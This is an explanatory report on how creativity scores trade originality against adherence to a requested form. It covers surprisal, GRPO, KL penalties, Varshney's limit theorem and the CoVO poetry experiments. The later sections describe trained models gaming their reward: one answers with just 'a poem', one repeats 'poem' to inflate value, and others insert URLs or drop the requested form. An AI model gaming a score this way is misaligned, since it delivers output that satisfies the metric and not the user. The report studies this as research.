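# The trade-off between originality and constraint adherence in generators optimised for creativity

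## What is a creativity score, and how is a generator optimised for one?

A creativity score is a number meant to measure how creative an output is, such as a poem, a product idea or a molecule. Researchers use these scores to compare generators, which today are mostly large language models. They also optimise generators for these scores, by searching for outputs that score higher or training the generator to produce them. Most scores measure both originality, which is how unusual an output is relative to a stated reference, and value, which is how good the output is and how well it does what someone asked for.

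A response can be original but have poor adherence, which is the degree to which it meets the requirements of the request. Suppose someone asks a model for a limerick about a cat that hates rain. A limerick has five lines. The first, second and fifth rhyme, and the third and fourth are shorter and share a different rhyme. The model returns seven unrhymed lines in which the rain is handwriting and the cat refuses to read it. The response is highly original because hardly any other answer would look like it, and some readers would prefer it to any limerick about a wet cat. But its adherence is poor because it isn't a limerick. Anyone designing a combined score, a single number computed from several components, has to decide how much the originality makes up for the poor adherence.

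### Why a definition of creativity has two parts

The pairing of originality and value comes from psychology, where it is called the standard definition of creativity. Runco and Jaeger gave it its usual wording in 2012: "Creativity requires both originality and effectiveness" (quoted in Abraham, 2023, *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*). Many psychologists write "useful", "fitting" or "appropriate" instead of "effective".

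The philosopher Margaret Boden adds a third condition in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, where a creative idea must be new, surprising and valuable. An idea can surprise because it is improbable, like an outsider winning the Derby, because it fits a familiar style in a way nobody had realised was possible, or because it seemed impossible until someone changed the rules of the style. Limericks are one of her examples. The supply of possible limericks will never run out, so a poet can be creative within the form, but a poet who wants a new sort of limerick, or a non-limerick that grows out of the form, might well turn to blank verse. On her account, the seven lines about the cat could be creative in the deepest sense and still be the wrong answer to the request.

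The standard definition of creativity requires both originality and usefulness, and neither is enough alone. *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (Kim and Runco, 2026) illustrates this with an aeroplane made of cinderblocks, which is highly original but useless, and a reinvented wheel, which is useful but not original at all. Kant had already remarked that there can be "original nonsense", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Creativity* (2023) treats as an early form of the same idea. Abraham cites a warning from 1955 that rare responses can come from ignorance, randomness or delusion. The warning applies with some force to machines, because random characters are about the easiest unusual text for a program to produce.

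Some philosophers reject the condition that something must be valuable to be creative. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too fast to be good even for torture, and hold that it may still be creative. The dispute matters less for a generator that answers requests, because a user who asks for a limerick should get one whether or not creativity requires value.

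### Measuring originality

Every automatic measure of originality involves choosing what to compare an idea with when judging whether it is new. Boden separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models and uses the weaker standard, novelty for the model, because checking it requires only a record of what the model produced before, whereas novelty in all of history is nearly impossible to confirm.

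Surprisal takes a language model's expectations as the reference. A model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. *LLM Review* (2026), a paper on creative writing by several models that comment on one another's drafts, averages this over a text of $n$ tokens, whose surprisals are $s_1$ to $s_n$:

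$$\bar{s} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{n}, \qquad s_t = -\log P(\text{token } t \mid \text{all tokens before it})$$

Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 1/100 have an average surprisal of about 2.0, using natural logarithms. If the last token also had probability 1/2, the average would be 0.69, so the one rare token accounts for most of the score. Dividing by the number of tokens, $n$, prevents a text from scoring higher just because it is longer. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, use surprisal as part of a training reward. They calculate it using the model as it was before this training, with the request included in the context, so it measures how unlikely the original model was to give this answer to this request. Surprisal alone cannot distinguish a good metaphor from gibberish, because both can be very unlikely.

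Other researchers measure distance in meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions, and the distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. What the distance runs from varies a good deal:

- In training, Albalak and colleagues take the average distance from eight answers that the untrained model gave to the same prompt. In evaluation they use 64 such answers and count only the distance to the nearest, which is stricter: a copy of one reference answer scores zero, however far it lies from the other 63.
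- *QUIET* (2026), a test in which models fill in blanks in a story, takes the distance from the centre of twelve models' answers for the same blank. This captures departure from the consensus, which is different from rarity of wording. A plain sentence can carry an idea that none of the other models had.
- *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) takes the distance from the input itself, the context and puzzle that the model received. Where requirements matter this is a risky reference, since an idea that ignores the puzzle altogether also lies far from it.

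A more literal approach is to look for word sequences that nobody has written before. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with Lu and colleagues' Creativity Index. For a chosen length $L$, the method calculates the share of a text's words that belong to no sequence of $L$ or more words found in a reference collection, here a web corpus of about 1.4 trillion tokens. The index is the sum of these shares over a range of lengths. New wording is a loose measure of creativity, and raters in *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found most expressions with highly novel word sequences uncreative.

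A score can also measure originality by overlap with existing works, with less overlap counting as more original. Franceschelli and Musolesi look for the longest run of tokens that a generated poem shares with any of about 84,000 public-domain poems. Without further training, Meta's open-weight Llama model produced one poem that shared a run of 149 tokens, which is copying. A short overlap rules out only copying from that collection, and an uncopied poem can still use a familiar comparison, such as love to a rose.

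A score can also combine references. *CLIN* (2026), a framework for scoring short Persian literary texts, multiplies a text's rarity in the language at large by its distance from other texts on the same topic. To score high, a text about rain must be unusual both in the language as a whole and among texts about rain.

### Originality and diversity

Some measures called "novelty" measure what this report calls diversity, which is how much a set of outputs for one request differ from one another. NoveltyBench, a benchmark of open-ended prompts, has a model answer each prompt ten times. A classifier then compares the ten answers only with one another and groups those that are essentially the same. The number of groups is the novelty score.

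A model can have originality or diversity without the other. Ten paraphrases of the handwriting image are all original relative to what models usually write, but they have almost no diversity. Ten limericks with ten different stock plots (the cat buys an umbrella, the cat moves to Spain) are diverse but all ordinary. In Albalak and colleagues' picture of the contrast, greater diversity spreads the answers out around the same centre, while greater originality, which they call deviation, moves them away from the reference answers.

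Diversity is a property of a set of outputs, but training requires a score for each output, so researchers score each one by how much it contributes to the set's diversity. A method called DARLING groups the answers to a prompt by meaning, then scores each answer by the proportion of the other answers that fall outside its group. Among eight answers, one that shares its meaning with two others scores 5/7, and one that shares its meaning with none scores 1. The same text can therefore score differently depending on the model's other answers in that round.

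### Kinds of requirement

The value part of a creativity score depends largely on how we check whether an output meets a requirement. A program can check some requirements exactly, such as the number of lines, the number of syllables in a line, or a word limit. Franceschelli and Musolesi trained models on requests that paired one of five tones (dark, happy, mysterious, reflective, romantic) with one of five forms (ballad, haiku, hymn, limerick, sonnet). For forms with a fixed metrical pattern, they checked lines and syllables by rule.

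Tone can't be checked by counting, so a person or a model has to judge whether a poem is happy. Franceschelli and Musolesi used a classifier that chose between the labels "happy" and "not happy". Other work uses a second language model with a list of criteria. A single request often contains both countable requirements and ones that need judgement. Albalak and colleagues use the prompt "Tell me a story in five sentences about a girl and her dog". Anyone can count the sentences, but a judge model rates qualities such as emotional resonance and narrative economy. A judge's scores come in degrees and are sometimes wrong, which gives an optimiser more room than a line count does.

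Other requirements must be met for the output to work at all. Code has to run, a molecule has to obey the rules of chemical bonding, and the answer to a sum has to be right. Software can often check these too, but failing one is more serious than missing a word limit, because a program that crashes has no other merits worth scoring. Kim and Runco describe a scoring system for open-ended mathematics tasks in which a computer algebra system first tests whether a submission violates any of the task's mathematical constraints. A submission that violates one gets no credit for usefulness, and only the rest are ranked by performance.

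### From a score to a generator

Once there is a combined score, somebody has to choose how to combine. Designers may add the components, with or without weights, or multiply them, and some evaluators keep them apart and look for the outputs that no other output beats on every count (the Pareto front). Plain addition is enough to show how optimisation works. Take four answers to the limerick request, with invented marks out of ten:

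| Answer | Originality | Value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a competent limerick with a stock joke | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| B: a limerick with a slightly fresher joke | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| C: the seven unrhymed lines | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| D: a dull remark about the weather | 1 | 0 | 1 |

C gets 5 for value because it is about the right cat, has a fitting tone, and is well written. It lost marks for not being a limerick, but too few to matter.

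The simplest method of optimisation is best-of-N sampling, which generates several outputs, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The model does not change. With these four answers, the user receives C.

Evolutionary search repeats the selection. A program makes random changes to a set of candidates, keeps those that score best, and breeds the next generation from them. Here it might keep B and C, alter each in several ways and score the results. If the descendants of C keep scoring higher, the limericks disappear within a few rounds. In the image-making programs that Boden describes, a person picked the most pleasing patterns at every generation. Boden thinks that making the changes is relatively easy and that the hard part is stating our aesthetic values clearly, which an automatic score attempts to do.

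Reinforcement learning changes the model. The model produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and training adjusts the model so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely. Much of the recent work on creativity uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of $G$ outputs to the same prompt and each output competes with the rest of its group. The advantage of output $i$, whose reward is $r_i$, is

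$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, the typical distance of the rewards from that mean. Training makes an output with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much a single update can exploit the change.

For the four answers the rewards are 7, 9, 15 and 1. Their mean is 8. They differ from it by −1, 1, 7 and −7, which gives a standard deviation of 5 (dividing by the number of outputs), so the advantages are:

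- A: −0.2
- B: +0.2
- C: +1.4
- D: −1.4

The update reinforces the unrhymed lines seven times as strongly as the better limerick. Answer A, a correct limerick, becomes slightly less likely only because C is in the group. Without C, the mean would fall to about 5.7 and A's advantage would be about +0.4. All the tokens of an output also share the same advantage, so the update reinforces the missing rhymes along with the handwriting image that earned the reward.

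Many GRPO set-ups include a brake, the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the same model before training. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price, and Franceschelli and Musolesi compare $\beta = 0$, which is no penalty at all, with $\beta = 0.05$. For an output $x$ to a request $z$, the divergence is the average, over the outputs that the model in training now produces, of

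$$\log \pi_\theta(x \mid z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x \mid z)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The second term, minus sign included, is the surprisal of $x$ under the reference model. If the originality reward is surprisal under that same model, then the reward pays for the very thing the penalty charges for, apart from scaling for length, and a higher $\beta$ takes back more of the payment. The first term charges the model for piling its probability onto a few outputs, so the penalty also works against a model that writes the same poem every time.

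The formula has no term for rhyme or metre. The penalty helps preserve the limerick form only to the extent that the reference model could already write limericks, which may not be very well. Before any creativity training, the Llama model in Franceschelli and Musolesi's poetry experiments met the line-level requirements in 36% of the poems that had them.

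## Why does pushing for originality tend to break form and style?

Neither the KL penalty nor a typical originality measure has a term for rhyme or metre. This matters because limericks that drift away from the ordinary usually stop being limericks. Four mechanisms help to explain why. They rest on different assumptions, and a generator can be affected by one without the others.

### Few possible outputs are acceptable

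Very few possible five-line texts are limericks, so a generator that starts from a good limerick and changes it at random will probably end up with something else.

Suppose a request has $k$ requirements and the current output meets all of them. A change leaves each requirement intact with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{all } k \text{ survive}) = 0.9^k$$

which is 0.59 for five requirements and 0.35 for ten. A second change of the same kind also takes the five-requirement text down to 0.35, provided that changes never repair earlier damage.

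Real requirements are seldom independent. Replacing the last word of a line can spoil both the rhyme and the syllable count. If each requirement still survives a change with probability 0.9, overlapping failures like this mean that more changes break nothing. At the extreme, every harmful change breaks every requirement, so all of them survive with probability 0.9 however many there are. Failures can also exclude one another. No single change can make a text both too long and too short, so a minimum and a maximum length both survive with probability 0.8, slightly below the 0.81 that independence would give. If ten requirements each fail a tenth of the time and no two ever fail together, every change breaks exactly one of them. With a survival probability of 0.9 per requirement, the chance of keeping all of them can therefore be anything between 0.5 and 0.9 for five requirements, and between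 0 and 0.9 for ten.

Raising a language model's sampling temperature changes its output in a nearly undirected way. It flattens the next-token probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often regardless of their effect on the sentence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) describes low temperatures as accurate but repetitive, and high ones as more diverse but with more errors. *Combinatorial Creativity* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2025) cites story-writing experiments in which higher temperature was associated with slightly more novelty and less coherence.

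Changing the model itself has a similar effect. In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) ran prompts such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise" through a model, identified the internal weights that mattered most for the creative prompts but not for the plain ones, and scaled those weights up. They asked six models for creative uses of everyday objects. Human raters found the altered models' answers more original (by 0.36 standard deviations on average) and more surprising (by 0.43), but less useful. One answer, to hollow out a book and glue in strips of wood to make a marimba, was rated 1.12 standard deviations above the raters' own averages for originality and 0.42 below for utility. The researchers chose each model's settings by its score on a different test and did not optimise the answers that people rated, so pushing for creativity without regard for usefulness was apparently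 enough to make the answers less useful.

An optimiser that also checks the requirements can discard outputs that fail them. With ten independent requirements, it needs only about three attempts for each output that passes, but with fifty it needs roughly 190. The number of attempts needed to find a good original output therefore grows quickly with the number of requirements the user sets.

### A convention is something the reference model expects

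A style consists partly of what its examples share. Many limericks open by introducing a person from some town, so a model trained on enough of them will give that opening a high probability. If the probability is 0.6, the opening has a surprisal of 0.51 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). An opening with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9 nats. Replacing the standard opening with this one therefore raises the surprisal by 6.4 nats, whether or not the new opening is any good.

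Rhyme works the same way. If ten rhyming words share 95% of the probability equally at the end of the last line, each has a surprisal of about 2.4 nats, whereas a non-rhyming word with a probability of 0.0001 has 9.2. A rare rhyme with a probability of 0.005 would have 5.3, so the generator gets some reward for being inventive within the form, but more for breaking it.

This assumes that the measure uses the probability of the wording, and that the reference model has learned the convention. A model that has barely learned the limerick form won't predict the rhyme, so rhyming will lower the originality score only a little. The better the reference model predicts the form, the more an output raises its score by breaking it. A measure of distance in meaning should penalise convention less, since a limerick about rain as handwriting can be about as far from the usual cat poems as free verse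 on the same idea.

Originality scores also depend on whether the model is given the request. Limericks are rare among all texts, but their features become likely once someone has asked for one. Franceschelli and Musolesi's surprisal takes the request into account, so asking for a limerick lowers the originality reward for writing one.

*Calibrated Surprise* (2026) relates surprise to constraints in almost the opposite way. It measures creative quality by mutual information,

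$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $X$ stands for the writer's choices, $Y$ for the constraints on them, and $H$ for entropy, which is average surprisal. The score is high when the choices are hard to predict in general but easy to predict for someone who knows the constraints. The last word of a good limerick might be like that: an improbable word in most contexts, and the only possible one given the rhyme, the metre and the joke. Here the form earns credit. The computational evidence is small, at 20 pairs of texts in Chinese and English. Still, the formula makes it clear that the conflict between surprise and convention depends a good deal on what the reference model has been told.

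### Adherence has a ceiling and surprisal does not

A limerick with the right lines, rhymes, metre and subject already meets its constraints, but its wording can always become rarer. If rarity is measured as surprisal under a reference model, a program that picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 averages at least 11.5 nats per token, whatever probabilities the model assigns. Once a generator has learned the form, most of the remaining gains in its combined score come from originality.

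Franceschelli and Musolesi's reward shows the asymmetry, because it caps value but not originality. Value measures how well the model could guess the request from the output. To calculate it, they append a question such as "How would you describe this text?" to the poem. For each token in the actual request, they take its log-probability and subtract that of the model's most likely token at that point, then average the differences. Value therefore can't exceed 0, which it reaches when every token of the request is the model's most likely one. They calculate originality the same way but reverse the sign, so it starts at 0 and has no upper limit.

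Their value term has no lower limit either, so an output that ignores the request can lose a lot. A checklist marked from 0 to 5 offers less protection. If the component scores are added together, a text that fails the whole list still gets a higher total if doing so gains it more than five points for originality.

The formula behind their reward has another awkward property. They give value and originality equal weight. Write $z$ for the request and $x$ for the output. By Bayes' theorem, before any scaling for length,

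$$\log p(z \mid x) - \log p(x \mid z) = \log p(z) - \log p(x)$$

The left side is value plus originality. On the right, $\log p(z)$ is the same for every answer to one request, so the total ranks answers by $-\log p(x)$, which is how rare each text is regardless of the request. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out this interpretation themselves. It doesn't hold exactly in training, because they average each term over its own length and compare each token with the likeliest one. But in the unscaled version, gibberish can get the highest score even when value and originality have equal weight.

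When every output in a group meets the requirements, adherence adds the same amount to each reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean. Four correct limericks with originality marks of 1, 2, 2 and 3 get advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Marks of 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2 would give the same advantages, because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. A trivial difference in originality then affects the model as strongly as a large one.

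This pressure alone doesn't break the form. Once one poem in the group loses its rhymes, adherence differs between outputs again and counts against that poem. Training still favours the poem if, like the seven unrhymed lines about the cat, it gains more in originality than it loses in value.

### Strong optimisation finds outputs that nobody checked

Researchers usually validate a measure on ordinary outputs. For example, they might find that a judge model's scores agree well with human ratings on a hundred poems. Optimisation then selects the highest-scoring output from thousands, and that output may be far from ordinary.

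Suppose the judge is right about nearly every text, but gives one text in a thousand undeserved full marks because of some quirk. A check on 100 random poems has about a 10% chance of including such a text. Best-of-10 sampling includes one about 1% of the time, so the user will rarely notice anything wrong. The chance rises to 63% with best-of-1,000 and to over 99% with best-of-5,000. With the same judge, a larger search is more likely to select one of these texts, because it is more likely to find one and an undeserved full mark beats a deserved 8 out of 10.

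This can happen only if the measure has a flaw that overrates some outputs and the generator can produce those outputs. Both conditions are easy to meet when the judge is a language model and the output is free text. Reinforcement learning can exploit the flaw more than sampling can, because once it finds such an output, it makes similar ones more likely. A quirk that began in one output in a thousand may become common.

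Pushing for originality makes this worse, because the combined score rewards the generator for moving away from ordinary texts, on which the value measure was validated. A classifier trained on happy and sad poems may not reliably classify a poem unlike any of them. Franceschelli and Musolesi compare each token with the most likely one partly for a related reason. They find that the comparison helps balance value and originality where too much weight on originality would take the model too far from one that already performs well.

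### Varshney's limit theorem

All four mechanisms depend on the design of the score or the generator. Lav Varshney, an information theorist, asked more generally how novel any generator's output can be on average if its average quality must stay above some level. He published the answer in *Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019), using a model he had laid out in a 2017 talk, *On Data-Driven Creativity*.

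In this model, a creative domain has a set of components, and an artifact is any combination of them, ignoring order. Cooking is the natural example, with ingredients as components and recipes as artifacts, since Varshney had helped build IBM's recipe generator, Chef Watson. The artifacts that already exist form the known set. Each artifact has a non-negative number for quality, such as a prediction of how pleasant a dish will taste, and another for novelty, which also depends on the known set.

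Varshney mostly measures novelty by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an artifact changes an observer's beliefs. If the observer gives each possible belief $b$ a probability $P(b)$ beforehand and $P(b \mid a)$ after seeing artifact $a$, then

$$s(a) = \sum_b P(b \mid a)\, \log \frac{P(b \mid a)}{P(b)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from old beliefs to new ones. It depends on the observer. *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (2013) notes that the same artifact can be novel to one observer and familiar to another. The divergence also differs from surprisal. A string of random characters has very high surprisal, but a reader who has seen random strings before learns almost nothing from another one.

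The model ignores how a generator works and treats it as a probability distribution over artifacts. The limit is

$$S(Q) = \max_{\text{generators with } E[q] \ge Q} E[s]$$

In words, this is the highest average novelty $E[s]$ among all generators whose average quality $E[q]$ is at least $Q$. The following example uses a domain of three plantain desserts with invented marks. Each dessert has a fixed novelty to keep the arithmetic easy.

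| Dessert | Novelty | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A: plain plantain cake | 1 | 9 |
| B: plantain cake with saffron | 5 | 8 |
| C: plantain cake with beer and black tea | 6 | 3 |

If the required quality is 3 or less, the most novel generator always serves C, and $S(Q)$ is 6. At a required quality of 6, it serves B 60% of the time and C 40%, for an average novelty of 5.4. At 8 it always serves B, and novelty is 5. At 9 it must always serve A, and novelty drops to 1. Raising the required quality from 3 to 8 lowers novelty by one point, and raising it from 8 to 9 lowers novelty by four more.

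The curve never rises, almost by definition, because a higher standard only rules out generators. Its shape is more informative. Varshney shows that average Bayesian surprise equals the mutual information between the artifact and the known set, which gives $S(Q)$ the same form as the capacity-cost function in Claude Shannon's theory of communication. In Shannon's theory, each signal a sender can choose has a cost, such as transmitter power, and the function gives the most information that can get through a noisy channel for a given average cost. The generator corresponds to the sender's way of choosing signals, and the quality standard to the power budget. Engineers use Shannon's limits to see how far a real system falls short of the best possible one, and Varshney wants something similar for creativity.

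The limit also depends on how mature the domain is. A new artifact can change people's beliefs enormously if they know only a few others, and the formula may even give an infinite surprise. Once they know thousands, one more changes little, so less novelty is available at any given quality. The 2019 paper extends the result to an audience whose members know different things, and to a quality function that has to be estimated from samples.

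None of this shows how close a particular trained model is to the limit. A generator that serves A and C equally often has an average quality of 6 and an average novelty of 3.5, and switching to B would raise these to 8 and 5. In *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, Varshney and Varshney (2023) summarise the theorem as meaning that, on average, higher quality implies lower novelty. That is fair for the best generators, but a generator below the curve can still improve on both. They also note that although constraints reduce what an optimal system can do, people are often more creative with more constraints. A University of Illinois page on the research treats whether particular systems are close to the limit as a separate question.

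The limit is also about averages, while a user gets one output at a time. The best generator at a required average quality of 6 produces the unpleasant beer cake two times in five. Varshney's second version uses pass marks instead. It gives the highest probability that novelty passes its mark, provided that quality passes its own mark with at least a given probability. But the two passes need not come from the same artifact. With marks of 4 for novelty and 7 for quality, the generator that alternates between A and C passes each test half the time but never produces a dessert that passes both.

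A limerick poses a further problem because word order matters. One could define each component as a word and its position in the poem, and have the quality function check the rhymes. The theorem would then apply, but someone would still have to work out the curve for that enormous domain before saying how close a language model comes to it.

PsyPost's *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur level creativity* reports that David Cropley's model defines novelty as the inverse of effectiveness. The model therefore assumes the trade-off and can't be evidence for it. Varshney, by contrast, defines novelty and quality separately. If one dessert were both the most novel and the best, Varshney's curve would be flat and there would be no trade-off.

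*Combinatorial Creativity*, by Schapiro, Varshney and colleagues, comes closest to an experimental test. The researchers built a network of concepts joined by lettered links and trained small language models on it. Each model then had to write a path from one concept to another, using certain letters and avoiding others. Longer paths and rarer letters counted as more novel. Novelty fell as the number of required and forbidden letters grew, in models with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. The researchers compare this result with the 2019 limit and suggest that the trade-off is fundamental to today's language models.

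That conclusion seems too strong. Their largest model is tiny by current standards, as they acknowledge. The most common failure was inventing a concept or link that didn't exist, and this became much rarer at 100 million parameters. Their definitions also allow a path to be any length and to retrace its steps. Under those definitions, an ideal generator could keep adding novelty while obeying every constraint, so the decline they measured reflects how these models behave, not a theoretical limit.

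## What happened when language models were trained on value plus originality?

Franceschelli and Musolesi trained two small language models, Llama and Qwen, to write poems that score well on value plus originality. Llama almost stopped copying existing poems, but it also almost stopped writing poems with the right number of lines. Adding a KL penalty restored most of the line structure and brought back very little copying. Qwen changed much less. In two further experiments, on mathematics and on everyday requests, training for originality did little or no measured harm.

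The researchers first posted the work in February 2025 and have revised it since. They call their reward CoVO, short for Context-based score for Value and Originality.

### Deriving the score

CoVO starts from mutual information, here for a single request $z$ and a single output $x$:

$$I(z, x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x)$$

This is high when the request makes the output much more likely than it would otherwise be. Next, Franceschelli and Musolesi give each term its own weight:

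$$\lambda_1 \log p(x \mid z) - \lambda_2 \log p(x)$$

By Bayes' theorem, $\log p(x)$ equals $\log p(x \mid z) + \log p(z) - \log p(z \mid x)$. Substituting this and collecting terms gives

$$(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2) \log p(x \mid z) + \lambda_2 \log p(z \mid x) - \lambda_2 \log p(z)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given request, so it can go. Writing $\lambda_v$ for $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_o$ for $\lambda_2 - \lambda_1$ leaves the score:

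$$s = \lambda_v \log p(z \mid x) - \lambda_o \log p(x \mid z)$$

The first part is value and the second is originality.

The derivation also shows that ordinary mutual information, which has $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, does not reward originality, because $\lambda_o$ is then zero. A reward for originality appears only as $\lambda_1$ shrinks. With the equal weights that the researchers used, $\lambda_1$ is zero, so the unscaled score rewards only the rarity of the text.

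In practice, two normalisations change this somewhat. The first divides each part by its number of tokens, but a very short text can still score well because a few unlikely words can give it a high average.

The second compares each token with the most likely token at the same point. Suppose a word in a poem has a probability of 0.02. If the most likely word there had a probability of 0.9, the poem's word contributes $\log(0.9/0.02)$, or about 3.8, to originality before averaging. If the most likely word had a probability of only 0.03, the poem's word contributes about 0.4, because no word was very likely at that point. Without this normalisation it would contribute 3.9 in both cases. The researchers wanted to bring the two parts closer in size, because a model usually gives a high probability to text it has just sampled but a low one to any particular wording of the request, which could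 be worded in many ways.

For poems, value measured how well the original model could predict the rest of the instruction, such as "happy limerick poem of high, award winning quality", from the finished text and the opening "Write a". Only the tone and the form vary between requests. A missing rhyme or an extra line lowers value only if it makes the word "limerick" harder to predict, and that word is one of about nine tokens in the average. If losing the form made "limerick" fifty times less likely relative to the model's best guess, value would fall by about 0.4. The published originality scores for Llama's poems run from about 0 to 2.4, so higher originality could easily offset that loss.

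### The poetry experiment

The two models were Meta's Llama-3-8B, with eight billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B, with three billion. Neither had been trained to follow instructions, so each prompt began with three example requests answered with poems by Robert Frost, Emily Dickinson and William Carlos Williams. The training requests covered all 25 pairings of the five tones and five forms. For each request, the model wrote four poems of at most 256 tokens, and GRPO compared their scores. The researchers trained each model once without a KL penalty and once with $\beta = 0.05$.

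Afterwards every model wrote five poems for each of the 25 training requests and five for each of 25 new ones, with unfamiliar tones and forms such as a solemn tanka (a Japanese form with five lines). These are the results on the training requests:

| Model | Line-level adherence | Syllable-level adherence | Longest copied passage (tokens) | Tone adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.360 | 0.162 | 149 | 0.634 |
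| Llama, CoVO | 0.080 | 0.061 | 8 | 0.662 |
| Llama, CoVO and KL penalty | 0.300 | 0.132 | 16 | 0.661 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.520 | 0.102 | 8 | 0.817 |
| Qwen, CoVO | 0.440 | 0.126 | 7 | 0.744 |
| Qwen, CoVO and KL penalty | 0.440 | 0.115 | 7 | 0.779 |

"Untrained" here means before the creativity training. The adherence figures for lines and syllables cover only the forms that have such rules.

Llama's fall from 0.360 to 0.080 is too large to put down to an unlucky sample of poems. The penalised model's smaller drop, from 0.360 to 0.300, could be due to chance, so it may not have lost any adherence. Results on the new requests were similar, with line-level adherence of 0.413 before training, 0.240 after training without the penalty and 0.347 after training with it. But each row of the table comes from a single training run, and a second run with the same settings could give different results.

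Training also shortened the average copied passage, from 9.6 tokens to 4.7 without the penalty and 5.1 with it. The longest passage, at 149 tokens, came from Robert Louis Stevenson's "My Shadow", which the untrained Llama reproduced almost in full when the researchers asked for a happy sonnet. Leaving out that poem would lower the untrained average only to about 8.5, still well above both trained averages.

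Without the penalty, only one of Llama's 25 limericks opened with anything like "There once was a man", and that one was about an old dog. With the penalty, many more used some version of the traditional opening. The unpenalised limericks kept the playful tone of the form, which helps explain how a model could drop the traditional opening without losing much value.

Training barely changed the CoVO scores, and neither trained version of either model differed significantly from the untrained one on value or originality. Franceschelli and Musolesi suggest that the two components may work against each other, as in Varshney's limit theorem. Llama copied less after training, which is a real gain, but it lost most of its line structure without a clear gain in CoVO score, so it is hard to describe its result as trading form for originality. The score hardly depends on line structure, so training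 on it did little to preserve that structure.

Qwen had less to gain because it rarely copied before training. Its line-level adherence fell by eight points with or without the KL penalty, a drop that could be due to chance. On the new requests, adherence fell from 0.600 to about 0.50, which makes chance a little less likely, but the penalty again made almost no difference. The evidence that a KL penalty protects form therefore comes from only one model.

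Tone adherence rose slightly for Llama and fell for Qwen. Llama's change is well within the margin of error, while Qwen's fall without the penalty is close to its edge. The automatic classifier produced these figures. No people rated the poems, so we don't know whether readers would have found the trained models' work more creative.

### Exploiting value and originality

The unpenalised Llama model sometimes raised its score without writing a better poem. It learned to use words associated with the requested tone, which make the request easier to guess. In one case it wrote only "a poem" and got one of the highest scores possible.

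The two-word phrase probably scored well on both value and originality. It repeats a word of the request, and such a short answer is very unlikely after a prompt containing three complete poems. Dividing by length also means that the text isn't penalised for being short.

Highly original poems failed in the opposite way, by ignoring the requested form. This model's most original poem for a training request was supposed to be a dark ballad, and ballads normally tell a story in rhyme. The complete text is "a little silver is / an awful way / a few / and it's all." It scored 2.150 for originality and −3.532 for value, a total of −1.382.

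Four other Llama poems show how little the total depends on form:

| Request and model | Lines | Value | Originality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy sonnet, untrained (the copy of "My Shadow") | 16 instead of 14 | −4.485 | 0.017 | −4.468 |
| Poignant tanka, untrained | 3 instead of 5 | −4.280 | 2.416 | −1.864 |
| Nostalgic couplet, CoVO | 3 instead of 2 | −3.443 | 1.814 | −1.629 |
| Solemn couplet, CoVO and KL penalty | 2, as requested | −4.083 | 1.957 | −2.126 |

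The copied sonnet had the lowest total of all the untrained model's poems, so the score does penalise copying. The tanka had the highest total: "if your dreams / cannot comfort you, / why not try reality?" It's a good joke, but it has only three of the five lines a tanka needs.

The couplet results are more surprising. The three-line poem scores about 0.5 higher overall than the real couplet because its value is higher, although the real couplet is slightly more original. The comparison is imperfect because the two poems were written for different requests. If "solemn" is harder to guess than "nostalgic", any solemn couplet will start with a lower value. GRPO avoids this problem in training by comparing only poems written for the same request.

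The doctoral thesis *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Creativity* (Franceschelli, 2025) describes earlier attempts to balance value and originality. One approach standardised each separately, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that originality, which varied more, would not dominate the sum. The standardised versions drifted further from the original model. They put web addresses in the middle of poems, and one also inserted code fragments. Between 20% and 24% of their poems for the training requests contained such garbage or other incorrect words, compared with none from the untrained model. This may be because standardising magnifies small differences when all the outputs score about the same.

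The best example of an exploited value score also comes from the thesis. When asked for a reflective limerick, a model trained with running standardisation wrote a poem that includes the lines "It's a poem, man, / for all my poem to eat." The poem uses the word "poem" three times and ends by repeating "man". It scored −0.352 for value, very close to the maximum of 0, and 1.559 for originality. Its total of about 1.2 is far above that of any Llama poem in the table, though the researchers may have worded the value question differently in the two rounds of experiments.

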